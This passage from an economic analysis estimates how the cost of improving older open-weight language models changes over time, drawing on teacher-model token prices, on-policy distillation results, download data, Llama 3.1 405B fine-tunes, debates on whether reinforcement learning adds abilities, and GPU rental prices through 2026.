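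Money also limits how much effort goes into old models. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied a public contest to train one small language model as fast as possible. It estimates that each further 1% improvement now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, a 1% saving pays for itself only on a training bill of $250,000 or more. A team with a $365 run will use methods published by others, who are mostly working on newer models.

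The upper end of the range should still be taken seriously, because fine-tuning by reinforcement learning is new and DAPO showed how much an early recipe can be improved. Such savings tend to come soon after a technique appears. If a model is released just before a new technique, most of the five-year fall in its fine-tuning cost could come within the first year, while the fall might be very small for a model released just after.

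## 2025 to 2026: cheaper teacher models and better ways to learn from them

The worked example used an illustrative teacher price of $1 per million tokens and assumed it would fall fivefold each year. Price records since 2024 give a better basis for both numbers. Since 2025, developers have also adopted a method that lets a model learn from a teacher with far less computing.

### Paying a teacher to write or to grade

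A teacher can write examples for the student to imitate, or it can grade text that the student has written. Suppose a run needs T million tokens of examples, the teacher costs p dollars per million tokens, and the team keeps a share a of what it writes. Then

cost of writing = T × p ÷ a

The share can be well below 1. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba, when preparing examples for its Qwen3 models, threw out answers that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed, among other faults. If such a filter keeps half the text, the remaining examples cost twice as much.

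For grading, the cost depends on how much the student writes. With n problems, m attempts at each, an average of L million tokens per attempt, and a cost of q dollars for the teacher to read a million tokens,

cost of grading = n × m × L × q

Reading text is cheaper for a teacher model than writing it, because a chip can process many tokens of an existing text at once. A 32-billion-parameter teacher uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to read a token, so reading a billion tokens takes 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 44 GPU-hours. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 per GPU-hour, that costs about $120, or 12 cents per million tokens. The cost of generating the student's text is additional and is counted under computing.

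The cost of having a teacher model write training data depends on token prices. Iceclog's *AI Token Prices Hit Record Lows* reports that an index of what customers pay for tokens, from the data company Silicon Data, had dropped to $0.97 per million. The index covers a changing mix of models, so a particular open-weight teacher may cost more or less. Epoch AI recorded a price of $0.48 per million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, at its release in December 2024.

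| Teacher's job | Price per million tokens | Cost for a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, at the August 2026 index | $0.97 | $970 |
| Writing, DeepSeek-V3 at its release price | $0.48 | $480 |
| Grading, 32-billion-parameter teacher on rented H100s | $0.12 | $120 |
| Grading, Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion parameters per token | $0.08 | $84 |

The estimated costs of writing long solutions are probably too low, because Epoch's price assumes three input tokens for each output token, and output tokens usually cost more. The last row also leaves out the memory needed to hold the whole teacher, which takes up at least six H100s at 16-bit precision.

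Any model that returns text can write training examples, but grading a student's output requires the probability that the teacher assigns to each of the student's tokens. Anyone can calculate these probabilities with an open-weight model, but many paid services don't provide them.

### How fast the price of a given ability fell

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the cost of reaching a given test score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer at the time. Then they kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted

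log(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + b₂ × t

t is time in years, and b₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to reach a given score, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without the gain from cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 |
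| Competition mathematics | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 |
| Repairing software | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. Their "algorithms" include better training data, distillation and designs that use only part of the model for each token. The interval for software repair is so wide that the price there may not have fallen at all.

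The open-weight figures are more useful for teacher models. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. Part of the fall for closed models may come from shrinking profit margins. But the rates apply to a buyer who always switches to the best offer. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.4, so it may even have risen.

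The rate also varied with the score. In the highest band of science scores the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, and in the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. Waiting a year can therefore save a lot for a team that needs a teacher near the current frontier, but little for a team that needs only a modest one, which is already cheap.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the newest models are larger and write much longer answers. For example, if the price per token falls to a tenth but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as many tokens, the record score costs 10 times as much.

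These price falls come almost entirely from new models replacing old ones. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a closed model's price changing after release. Some old open-weight models even became more expensive when the cheapest hosts stopped offering them, but the study left out those increases. Prices will fall much more slowly for someone who insists on the same teacher each year than for someone who accepts any model with the same score.

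### Why an earlier estimate was much higher

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score on a test. In 2025 they reported that this price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. Matching the original GPT-4 on hard science questions, for example, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, with a fitted rate of decline of 40 times a year.

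Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figure. They measured the cost of running the whole test, which is higher for models that produce more text. Their data also starts in April 2024, after the first rush of price cuts, and includes almost ten times as many models per test.

Pricing whole tests instead of tokens seems to explain little of the gap between the studies. When Epoch tried it, the largest change among six trends was from 400 times a year to 200, though it had excluded reasoning models, which write the most. The later start date doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because Epoch's median rose from 50 to 200 when it dropped the data from before 2024. The number of models is a more convincing explanation. Epoch accepted trends based on as few as four prices, and so few points can distort a yearly rate, as they did in Scher's study of training compute.

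The disagreement is smaller at the top of the range, where a 31-fold fall in price each year is not far from Epoch's median of 50-fold. Neither rate can last long, because a price that fell 50-fold a year would drop more than 300 million-fold in five years.

### Prices in 2026

Token prices kept falling for most of 2026, though not steadily. YipitData, a market research company, found that the average price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many developers, fell about 15% between the start of the year and the end of March. At that pace, prices would roughly halve in a year. Silicon Data's token price index then fell by more than half, from about $2.07 in May to $0.97 on 31 August. Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May* attributes this drop to cheaper open-weight models.

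These averages also fall when customers move to weaker models, so they overstate the fall in the price of a given level of ability. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, attributed the index's decline to a split between a few companies that pay for frontier models and everyone else (Fortune, 2026). Cheaper chips can't have contributed much, because chip rents rose in 2026.

By November the trend toward cheaper teacher models was less clear. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, noted that Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in Google's new family, costs nearly as much as the family's much larger models. Cheap teachers may increasingly have to come from the developers of open-weight models.

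### How on-policy distillation works

The method that Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes has four steps:

1. The student writes several attempts at each problem, and the software records the probability that the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads each attempt and calculates the probability that it would have given to the same token in the same place.
3. The software compares the two probabilities for every token.
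4. Training makes the student less likely to choose tokens that it rated higher than the teacher did, and more likely to choose tokens that it rated lower.

The comparison in the third step is

penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 3%. The penalty is log(0.60 ÷ 0.03), or about 3.0. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 80%, the penalty is about −1.4, which works as a reward. The loss that training reduces is the average penalty over everything the student writes:

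loss = average of [log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)]

Statisticians call this quantity the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It reaches its minimum of zero when the student and the teacher give the same probabilities.

Thinking Machines gives an example in which the student had to work out how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treated the problem as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave its largest penalties to the words that began the mistaken reasoning and almost none to the final answer, which followed predictably from what came before. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single low score, without showing where the mistake was.

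Imitating the teacher's text also gives the student a signal on every token, but only in situations that occur in that text. A student that makes an early mistake soon reaches a situation that the examples never covered. On-policy distillation trains the student in those situations.

### What the method saves

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from the same version of the model, which had already learned from teacher-written examples, and both used only mathematics and programming problems. The last column shows the cost of the GPU-hours at $2.74 each.

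| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 | $49,100 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 | $4,900 |

Each percentage point gained on AIME 2024 cost about $3,900 through reinforcement learning and $250 through distillation. Neither figure includes the cost of the examples used to train the starting model or the cost of training the teacher. Outsiders can download the teacher for free, so the comparison is fair for most people who fine-tune a released model.

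Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result with its own training service. It first trained the base version of the same 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 published examples, which brought the score on AIME 2024 to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% by training on examples alone would have taken about 2 million of them.

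The table converts its FLOP counts into dollars at the chip speed and rent of the worked example.

| Route from 60% to 70% | Student's FLOP | Teacher's FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with free examples | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0 | $2,900 |
| Imitation, with newly written examples | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ | $9,300 |
| On-policy distillation | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | $320 |

On-policy distillation therefore takes about 9 times less computing than training on the teacher's examples if someone has already published suitable ones, and about 30 times less if the teacher must write them. A team that would otherwise have to buy the examples would save even more. Based on the student's FLOP, the team would have to buy about 31 billion tokens of extra text, which would cost about $30,000 at $0.97 per million.

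The baseline is the weakest part of this comparison, because the company extended a trend line to 2 million examples and nobody trained on that many. Imitation may level off before 70%. But the count may also overstate the compute distillation needs, since it assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, while the actual teacher had 8 billion parameters and performed slightly better.

The dollar figures are also best treated as minimums. By this arithmetic, the distillation run takes about 115 GPU-hours, compared with the 1,800 that Alibaba used. Alibaba's run achieved a larger gain and included programming, but much of the difference is probably because chips generate text far less efficiently than the FLOP-based estimate implies.

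In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines improved a model with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for the reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computing. The company says reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for a good strategy, and a student that copies the strategy can skip the search. This matters when the strategy can be taught to a different model, since anyone who has the improved version of the original can simply use it.

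The method can also work with very few problems. Thinking Machines trained a model on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem, and it roughly matched the teacher's score. A small team may therefore not need to pay for collecting a large dataset, an expense that would otherwise remain even when teacher tokens are cheap.

Like LoRA, on-policy distillation lowers the starting cost of fine-tuning a model released in December 2026, so its savings should not be counted in the yearly rate of decline.

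### When a teacher doesn't help

A higher-scoring model isn't necessarily a better teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters using two different teachers. The student closed more than 80% of the gap with the first teacher, a copy of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning. It learned nothing from the second, which had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher than the first.

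Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher helps only if it already reasons in a similar way to the student and has learned something that the student's earlier training didn't cover. The failed 7-billion-parameter teacher came from the same training process as the student, so the student had little to learn from it. A model of that size did become a useful teacher after further reinforcement learning.

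They measured similarity by counting how many of the most probable next tokens the two models shared. This overlap rose from about 72% to over 91% in successful runs but hardly changed in the failed run.

A poorly chosen teacher can also make the student worse. When Li and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model to teach the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored slightly higher.

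Having the student first imitate teacher-written answers can partly remedy low overlap. In another experiment, a student that imitated 200,000 such answers before switching to on-policy distillation ended up well ahead of one that skipped the first stage. But this brings back the cost of having the teacher write answers. If each answer had 5,000 tokens, the set would cost about $970 at the August price. Trying several teachers to find one that works also adds the cost of failed runs.

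Developers of the leading open-weight models mostly avoid the problem by making their own teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4 and several other models learned from specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields. The specialists are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model, which keeps the overlap high. To copy this approach, an outsider with an old model would first have to train the specialists, which requires the expensive reinforcement learning that distillation was supposed to replace.

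Learning from a teacher is also harder when answers are long. Li and colleagues let a teacher take over from the student partway through a solution. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher, because the teacher was continuing a text unlike anything it would have written. Training worked best with attempts of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above, which is a serious limit for tasks that take a model hours.

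One way to avoid paying for a separate teacher model is self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is given the correct solution. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models that reason at length before answering, and all five got worse at competition mathematics. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%.

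Kaur and colleagues then gave that model a larger teacher. The teacher raised the score to 39.2% when it had no access to the solutions, but lowered it to 35.0% when it did. A teacher that has the solution doesn't need to reconsider, so it penalises words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a model uses when it starts to check its work. Students trained this way wrote shorter answers and corrected themselves less often. When they were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they often did as well as before or better, so a team that tested only short answers could miss the decline.

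Self-distillation may still work with very short training attempts. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model averaged 34.0% before training. After training, it averaged 38.1% when the training attempts stopped after 256 tokens and 32.7% when they ran to 2,048. Scores varied unevenly between those lengths, so part of the difference may be chance.

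An earlier version of a model can also be a useful teacher, and it costs nothing to obtain. Thinking Machines trained a model on internal company documents, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

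### A cheaper teacher and a better teacher

As teacher prices fall, the owner of an old model can buy the same quality of teaching for less, which lowers D, the teacher's part of the bill. The owner can instead spend the same amount on a better teacher, which may raise the score the student can reach.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast models improve when the cost of running them stays fixed. By their figures, if a model answers half of a set of hard science questions correctly, a model at the same price a year later would answer about 66% correctly. For competition mathematics, the share would rise to about 90%. Science performance improved about half as fast with a fixed budget as without one, because much of the progress came from spending more on each answer.

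A better teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student, as the failed 7-billion-parameter teacher shows, but a suitable one can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. In Alibaba's comparison, the student solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts, both before and after reinforcement learning. Distillation raised the share to 93.3%. That is only one more problem out of thirty, though the share rose by the same amount on the 2025 competition. How much an old model can gain from a much newer teacher depends on the old model's size and earlier training.

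The cost of achieving a given improvement falls gradually as teacher models get cheaper, but it can fall suddenly when a better teacher or a better reinforcement learning method raises the highest score the student can reach.

A forecast must not count the same savings twice. If the price of teaching falls 27-fold in three years, a team can pay $36 for what used to cost $970, or it can still pay $970 and get the best teaching available at that price, but it can't get the better teaching for $36.

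The table shows what the $970 of teacher text would cost later if its quality stays fixed.

| Yearly fall in price | Basis | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Lowest band of science scores | $200 | $68 |
| 3 times | Central estimate | $36 | $4 |
| 4.6 times | Open-weight models, science questions | $10 | $0.50 |

The central estimate is close to the part of the measured fall that didn't depend on cheaper chips, which seems prudent after a year of rising rents. The fastest rate is physically limited by the computation that even a small model needs. A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process a billion tokens, which costs about $4 at October 2026 rents. A price of $0.50 would require either a model with about 130 million parameters that produces good solutions or an eightfold fall in rents.

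The cost of grading will probably fall more slowly than the cost of writing. A writer can be any model that produces good solutions, so the team can switch to a cheaper one every year. A grader has to resemble the student, and fewer new models will resemble it as it ages. If the team keeps the same grader, the cost of grading falls only as chip rents fall and code gets faster. But grading a billion tokens costs about $120, so it adds little to the bill even if it never gets cheaper.

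## 2024 to 2026: what happened to models a year or more after release

The falling cost of improving a model matters only if someone still wants to improve it years after its release. Few of today's popular open-weight families are more than three years old, so the record is short. But it shows which models people keep using and how much better one of them became after release.

### Which models stay in use

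*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. The table lists the most downloaded model in each size class on 23 May 2026.

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 13 months |
| 1 to 5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 207 million | 7 months |
| 7 to 9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 152 million | 22 months |
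| 10 to 50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68 million | 9 months |
| 50 to 100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 22 million | 22 months |
| 100 to 250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 38 million | 9 months |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 million | 16 months |

Four of the seven are more than a year old, and Llama 2, released in July 2023, is still in the top ten of three size classes. But the download counts are all-time totals, which favour older models, and any request for a model's files counts as a download. Llama 3.1 405B has 20.6 million downloads. A full copy is about 810 gigabytes, so 20.6 million full copies would total nearly 17 billion gigabytes. Most of the requests almost certainly fetched far less than the whole model.

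Automated software inflates the download counts further. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that it accounts for much of the traffic to models from before 2023. One popular program for running models downloads a small old model whenever its automated tests run. Longpre and colleagues therefore count only downloads within a year of a model's creation, and note that better or more efficient versions usually appear well within that time. This excludes the automated downloads of older models, but also any real use of them.

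Newly uploaded fine-tuned versions are better evidence, because somebody had to train them. Lambert and Brand count these, excluding repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads. Llama's share of these new versions fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. Meta had released few models since Llama 4 in April 2025, so most of that 11% probably started from models at least ten months old. Paying users stopped using Llama much sooner. On OpenRouter, Llama models handled 37% of open-model tokens in January 2025 but had dropped out of the monthly top ten by August.

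Most models get little use. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most downloaded models account for almost half of all downloads, while about half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Downloads can also fall quickly after a strong launch. Lambert and Brand compare each new model with the tenth most downloaded model of its size at the same age. MiniMax M2.1 had four times as many downloads as that benchmark after a week but only 0.8 times as many after three months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still had 20 times as many after six months.

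A popular base model therefore seems to attract fine-tuning for at least a year and a half, and perhaps two years or more. Nobody yet knows from experience what happens in years three to five.

### Llama 3.1 405B, nine and thirteen months on

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Nvidia published a heavily reworked version in April 2025, and Nous Research, a small American developer, published another in August.

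Nvidia began by making the model smaller, as *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes. Its engineers trained replacements for each block of the network that needed less compute, some without attention and some with narrower feed-forward layers. A search program then selected the combination that best fitted a machine with eight H100s. This cut the model to 253 billion parameters, and further training on 153 billion tokens restored the quality it had lost. That training took about 160,000 H100-hours by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or $440,000 at October 2026 rental prices. An owner can therefore change a released model's architecture to some extent, but retraining it afterwards is expensive.

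Nvidia then fine-tuned the smaller model on 33 million examples, almost 4 million of which contained long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model came close to DeepSeek-R1 on several tests but didn't beat it, so Nvidia added reinforcement learning on science questions, with 16 attempts at each. Nvidia dropped questions that a smaller sibling model already answered correctly at least three-quarters of the time, and moved gradually from easier questions to harder ones. This stage took about 140,000 H100-hours, or $384,000, and raised the score on hard science questions from 66.4% to 76.0%, above DeepSeek-R1's 71.5%.

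Nous Research kept all 405 billion parameters and used only supervised fine-tuning. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 5 million examples and 19 billion tokens, which the model went through roughly three times. To make many of the examples, software rewrote a web page as another kind of text (a Wikipedia article might become a rap song) and had a model write a task based on the new text, along with an answer. A different model judged the answer. Other examples came from about 1,000 kinds of task with automatic checks, and the team kept only solutions that passed.

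| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Nvidia's version | Hermes 4, reasoning on | Hermes 4, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 66.2% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 73.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 80.8% | 81.9% | 11.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 72.5% | 78.1% | 10.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 43.4% | 76.0% | 70.6% | 39.4% |

The original model's scores come from Nvidia, and Nous Research allowed somewhat longer answers, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the gains are far larger than these differences in testing could explain.

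Nearly all of Hermes 4's gain depends on reasoning at length before it answers. With reasoning off, it does worse than the original model on two of the four tests. The training taught the model to make good use of a long answer, so getting the improvement takes extra tokens for every question, which adds a running cost to the cost of training.

The Hermes 4 run took 71,616 GPU-hours on Nvidia Blackwell B200 chips. If a B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, as in the Llama 2 fine-tuning test, that equals about 179,000 H100-hours, or $490,000. The usual FLOP-based estimate is only about 95,000 H100-hours, or $260,000, so the small worked examples may also overstate how well chips perform in practice.

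Nobody could have bought this improvement the same way in July 2024, because DeepSeek-R1 didn't come out until six months later. Thirteen months after the model's release, the improvement cost several hundred thousand dollars in computing. Nvidia then published its training examples for anyone to use, which eliminated part of that cost. The cost therefore didn't fall at a steady yearly rate.

### The same gains on smaller models

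Nvidia also trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning examples. The model's score rose from 10.0% to 61.3% on AIME 2024 and from 25.3% to 54.1% on the hard science questions. The company skipped reinforcement learning for reasoning with this model, partly because small models had gained more from distillation in its early trials.

*Llama-Nemotron* doesn't give GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, but figures for other small models suggest how much less such work can cost. Nous Research trained a 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 in 4,454 B200-hours, a sixteenth of the GPU-hours it needed to train the large one on as many tokens. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that VibeThinker, with only 1.5 billion parameters, reached 74.4% on AIME 2025 after 3,900 H800-hours of further training, which cost $7,800. MiniMax-M1, with 456 billion parameters, scored 74.6% after further training that cost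 $535,000. For competition mathematics, the choice of model can therefore affect the cost more than several years of falling prices.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate to 50%, and its test score would jump even though it could already solve the problem.

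Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after the training. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the originals solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the team read an original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

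Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a model can learn to solve new problems even while the total it can solve falls. During training, the model usually makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so training on it further can't add to the problems the model can solve. The further training also makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves it unable to solve some other problems. In their run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

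Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable. Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, where the method could only discourage wrong answers. The resulting model outperformed the original on difficult tests when each had 256 attempts per problem.

Experiments with small models that researchers train from scratch explain much of the conflict, because the researchers know what each model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models to solve word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on such problems but never increased the share they could solve within 128 attempts. Reinforcement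 learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, increased that share on harder problems by up to 42%. Reinforcement learning failed on a type of story that made up 0.1% or less of the initial training text, but 1% was enough for it to work.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. Training on mixed problems mainly improves performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems lets the model solve a wider range of problems, but the model forgets easier material if this training goes on too long.

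Results differ on whether further training extends what a model can solve. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained to carry out multi-step knowledge tasks scored higher with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a team tested its own mathematics model and found the opposite. The original solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while the trained version solved 19 and none of the ten the original had missed. The team cancelled a longer run as a result, though it acknowledged that it hadn't tested recipes designed for prolonged training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that one such recipe, ProRL, kept extending what a model could do on some hard tasks but levelled off on others.

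The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can add abilities just beyond what a model already does, but that standard recipes add few new ones in well-covered subjects such as mathematics. Greater reliability alone can still be worth a lot to a buyer who cares about single-attempt scores, as it may have been in Nvidia's science training.

### Improvements that no budget can buy

Reinforcement learning costs more when correct answers are rarer, because a model that answers correctly with probability p needs on average 1/p attempts to produce one correct answer. Generating a 10,000-token attempt with a 32-billion-parameter model takes 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which costs about 0.12 cents at October 2026 rental prices.

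| Chance of success per attempt | Cost of one success | One success on each of 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 1 cent | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.20 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,200 | $12 million |
| None | no price | no price |

As before, these costs are minimums. Cheaper computing lowers the costs in the first three rows every year, but not in the last. As those costs fall, it can become affordable to learn from problems that were too rare to learn from at release.

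A team can estimate how far reinforcement learning could improve a model by sampling many attempts at each problem. Making 128 attempts at each of 500 problems costs about $80 by the same arithmetic. If the model solves 60% of the problems on one attempt and 80% within 128, then 75% is a plausible target for reinforcement learning, but 90% probably requires another method. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) lists distillation, search and tools among the ways to go further. The estimate doesn't prove that the model will never solve the remaining problems. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution.

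A teacher can show the student solutions it would never have found, but a small student may be unable to hold everything the teacher knows. The three sizes of Hermes 4 trained on equal numbers of tokens:

| Hermes 4 model | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA (short factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 55.4% | 5.5% |
| 70 billion | 73.5% | 17.9% |
| 405 billion | 81.9% | 25.8% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the mathematics score rises by half, while the factual score rises almost fivefold. Part of the gap reflects differences in the starting models' training data, since the smallest was built on a Qwen3 model and the others on Llama. Alibaba's own 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 5.6% on the factual questions, so Nous Research's training added almost no facts of this kind.

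More training on the missing facts would help, but only within the limits of what the model can store. At about 2 bits per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model can store about 28 billion bits, compared with 810 billion for the largest Hermes 4. A search tool can supply the facts instead, if the user accepts a model that has to look things up. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) similarly limits its claims for small models. It reports first-tier results on many reasoning tasks with checkable answers, but does not claim that a 3-billion-parameter model can replace the leading general models.

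Some improvements therefore cannot be bought for a given model at any price, however cheap chips and teacher models become. A forecast should exclude these cases before applying a yearly rate.

### When a better model is free

Few people would pay to improve a three-year-old model if they could download a better one for free. When Hermes 4 came out, thirteen months after its base model, a better free model was already available. Three months earlier, DeepSeek had released an updated R1 that beat Hermes 4 on all four tests in the table of Llama results. Qwen3-235B, also free, came close to Hermes 4 on most of them with little more than half its parameters. Anyone who wanted only those scores could have downloaded R1 instead of fine-tuning and saved several hundred thousand dollars.

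An old model may still be better than newer ones at other tasks. The largest Hermes 4, which was fine-tuned from Llama, scored 25.8% on the factual questions, compared with 22.0% for the updated R1 and 10.4% for Qwen3-235B. All three models could reason, but only Hermes 4 had the knowledge from Llama's original training.

The older model may also be smaller, which matters to someone who has only a phone or a single graphics card. This advantage lasts only until someone releases a better model of the same size, and developers release small models often.

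Other users already have a model in place, with their own tests, approvals and adapters. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so switching models means retraining it. An old model is also often better understood. Chen and colleagues were still experimenting on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in June 2026, 21 months after Qwen2.5 was released, and later teams can copy the settings that worked.

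These replies all describe a minority of users, but everyone would be affected if new open-weight releases stopped or became more restricted. The best free model would grow older each year, and fine-tuning would be the main way to improve on it. Meta's slowdown shows that a leading supplier can pull back, though so far Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Nvidia have more than filled the gap with popular models. While that continues, downloading a new model for free will often cost less than improving an old one.

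### Hosted services drop old models

Companies that host models have a reason to drop old ones, since each model takes up chips. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* set 12 June 2026 as the date when the company's fine-tuning service, Tinker, would retire Qwen3-32B, about 14 months after Alibaba released it. The list also included Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen3.5-27B, which was only a few months old. The company says it retires models when a better version appears or few customers use them. It recommends a replacement for each, though the replacement can be much larger, as with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, whose replacement has 9 billion parameters.

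Services that only run models also retire older ones. DigitalOcean's *Release Note* (2026) lists Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B among the models deprecated in August. Alibaba Cloud's *Service Upgrade* announces the retirement of hosted versions of its own Qwen2.5 models.

Users can still fine-tune a retired model because its weights remain available for download, but they have to rent a machine themselves, install software that still supports the model and pay for the hours when the machine is idle. Suppose this takes two extra days of staff time at the $4,000 a week used earlier. That adds $1,600 to the worked example, more than four times the $365 for computing. A small team with an old model can therefore pay more for staff even while the price of computing falls.

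## 2026: rented chips cost more, and AI agents do more of the work

Most people who want to improve an old model have to rent chips, and rental prices stopped falling in late 2025. SemiAnalysis put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, down from about $3.00 two years before. By March 2026 the price had risen almost 40%, to $2.35.

Those figures come from SemiAnalysis' monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, and each is the middle of a wide range. The price history in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that the middle half of March contracts ranged from $2.00 to $2.70. SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals and sells price data, so it knows this market well but has a stake in it.

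| Date | What the reading measures | Price per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | One-year contracts | about $3.00 |
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | $1.70 |
| October 2025 | On-demand rental | $2.20 to $3.00 |
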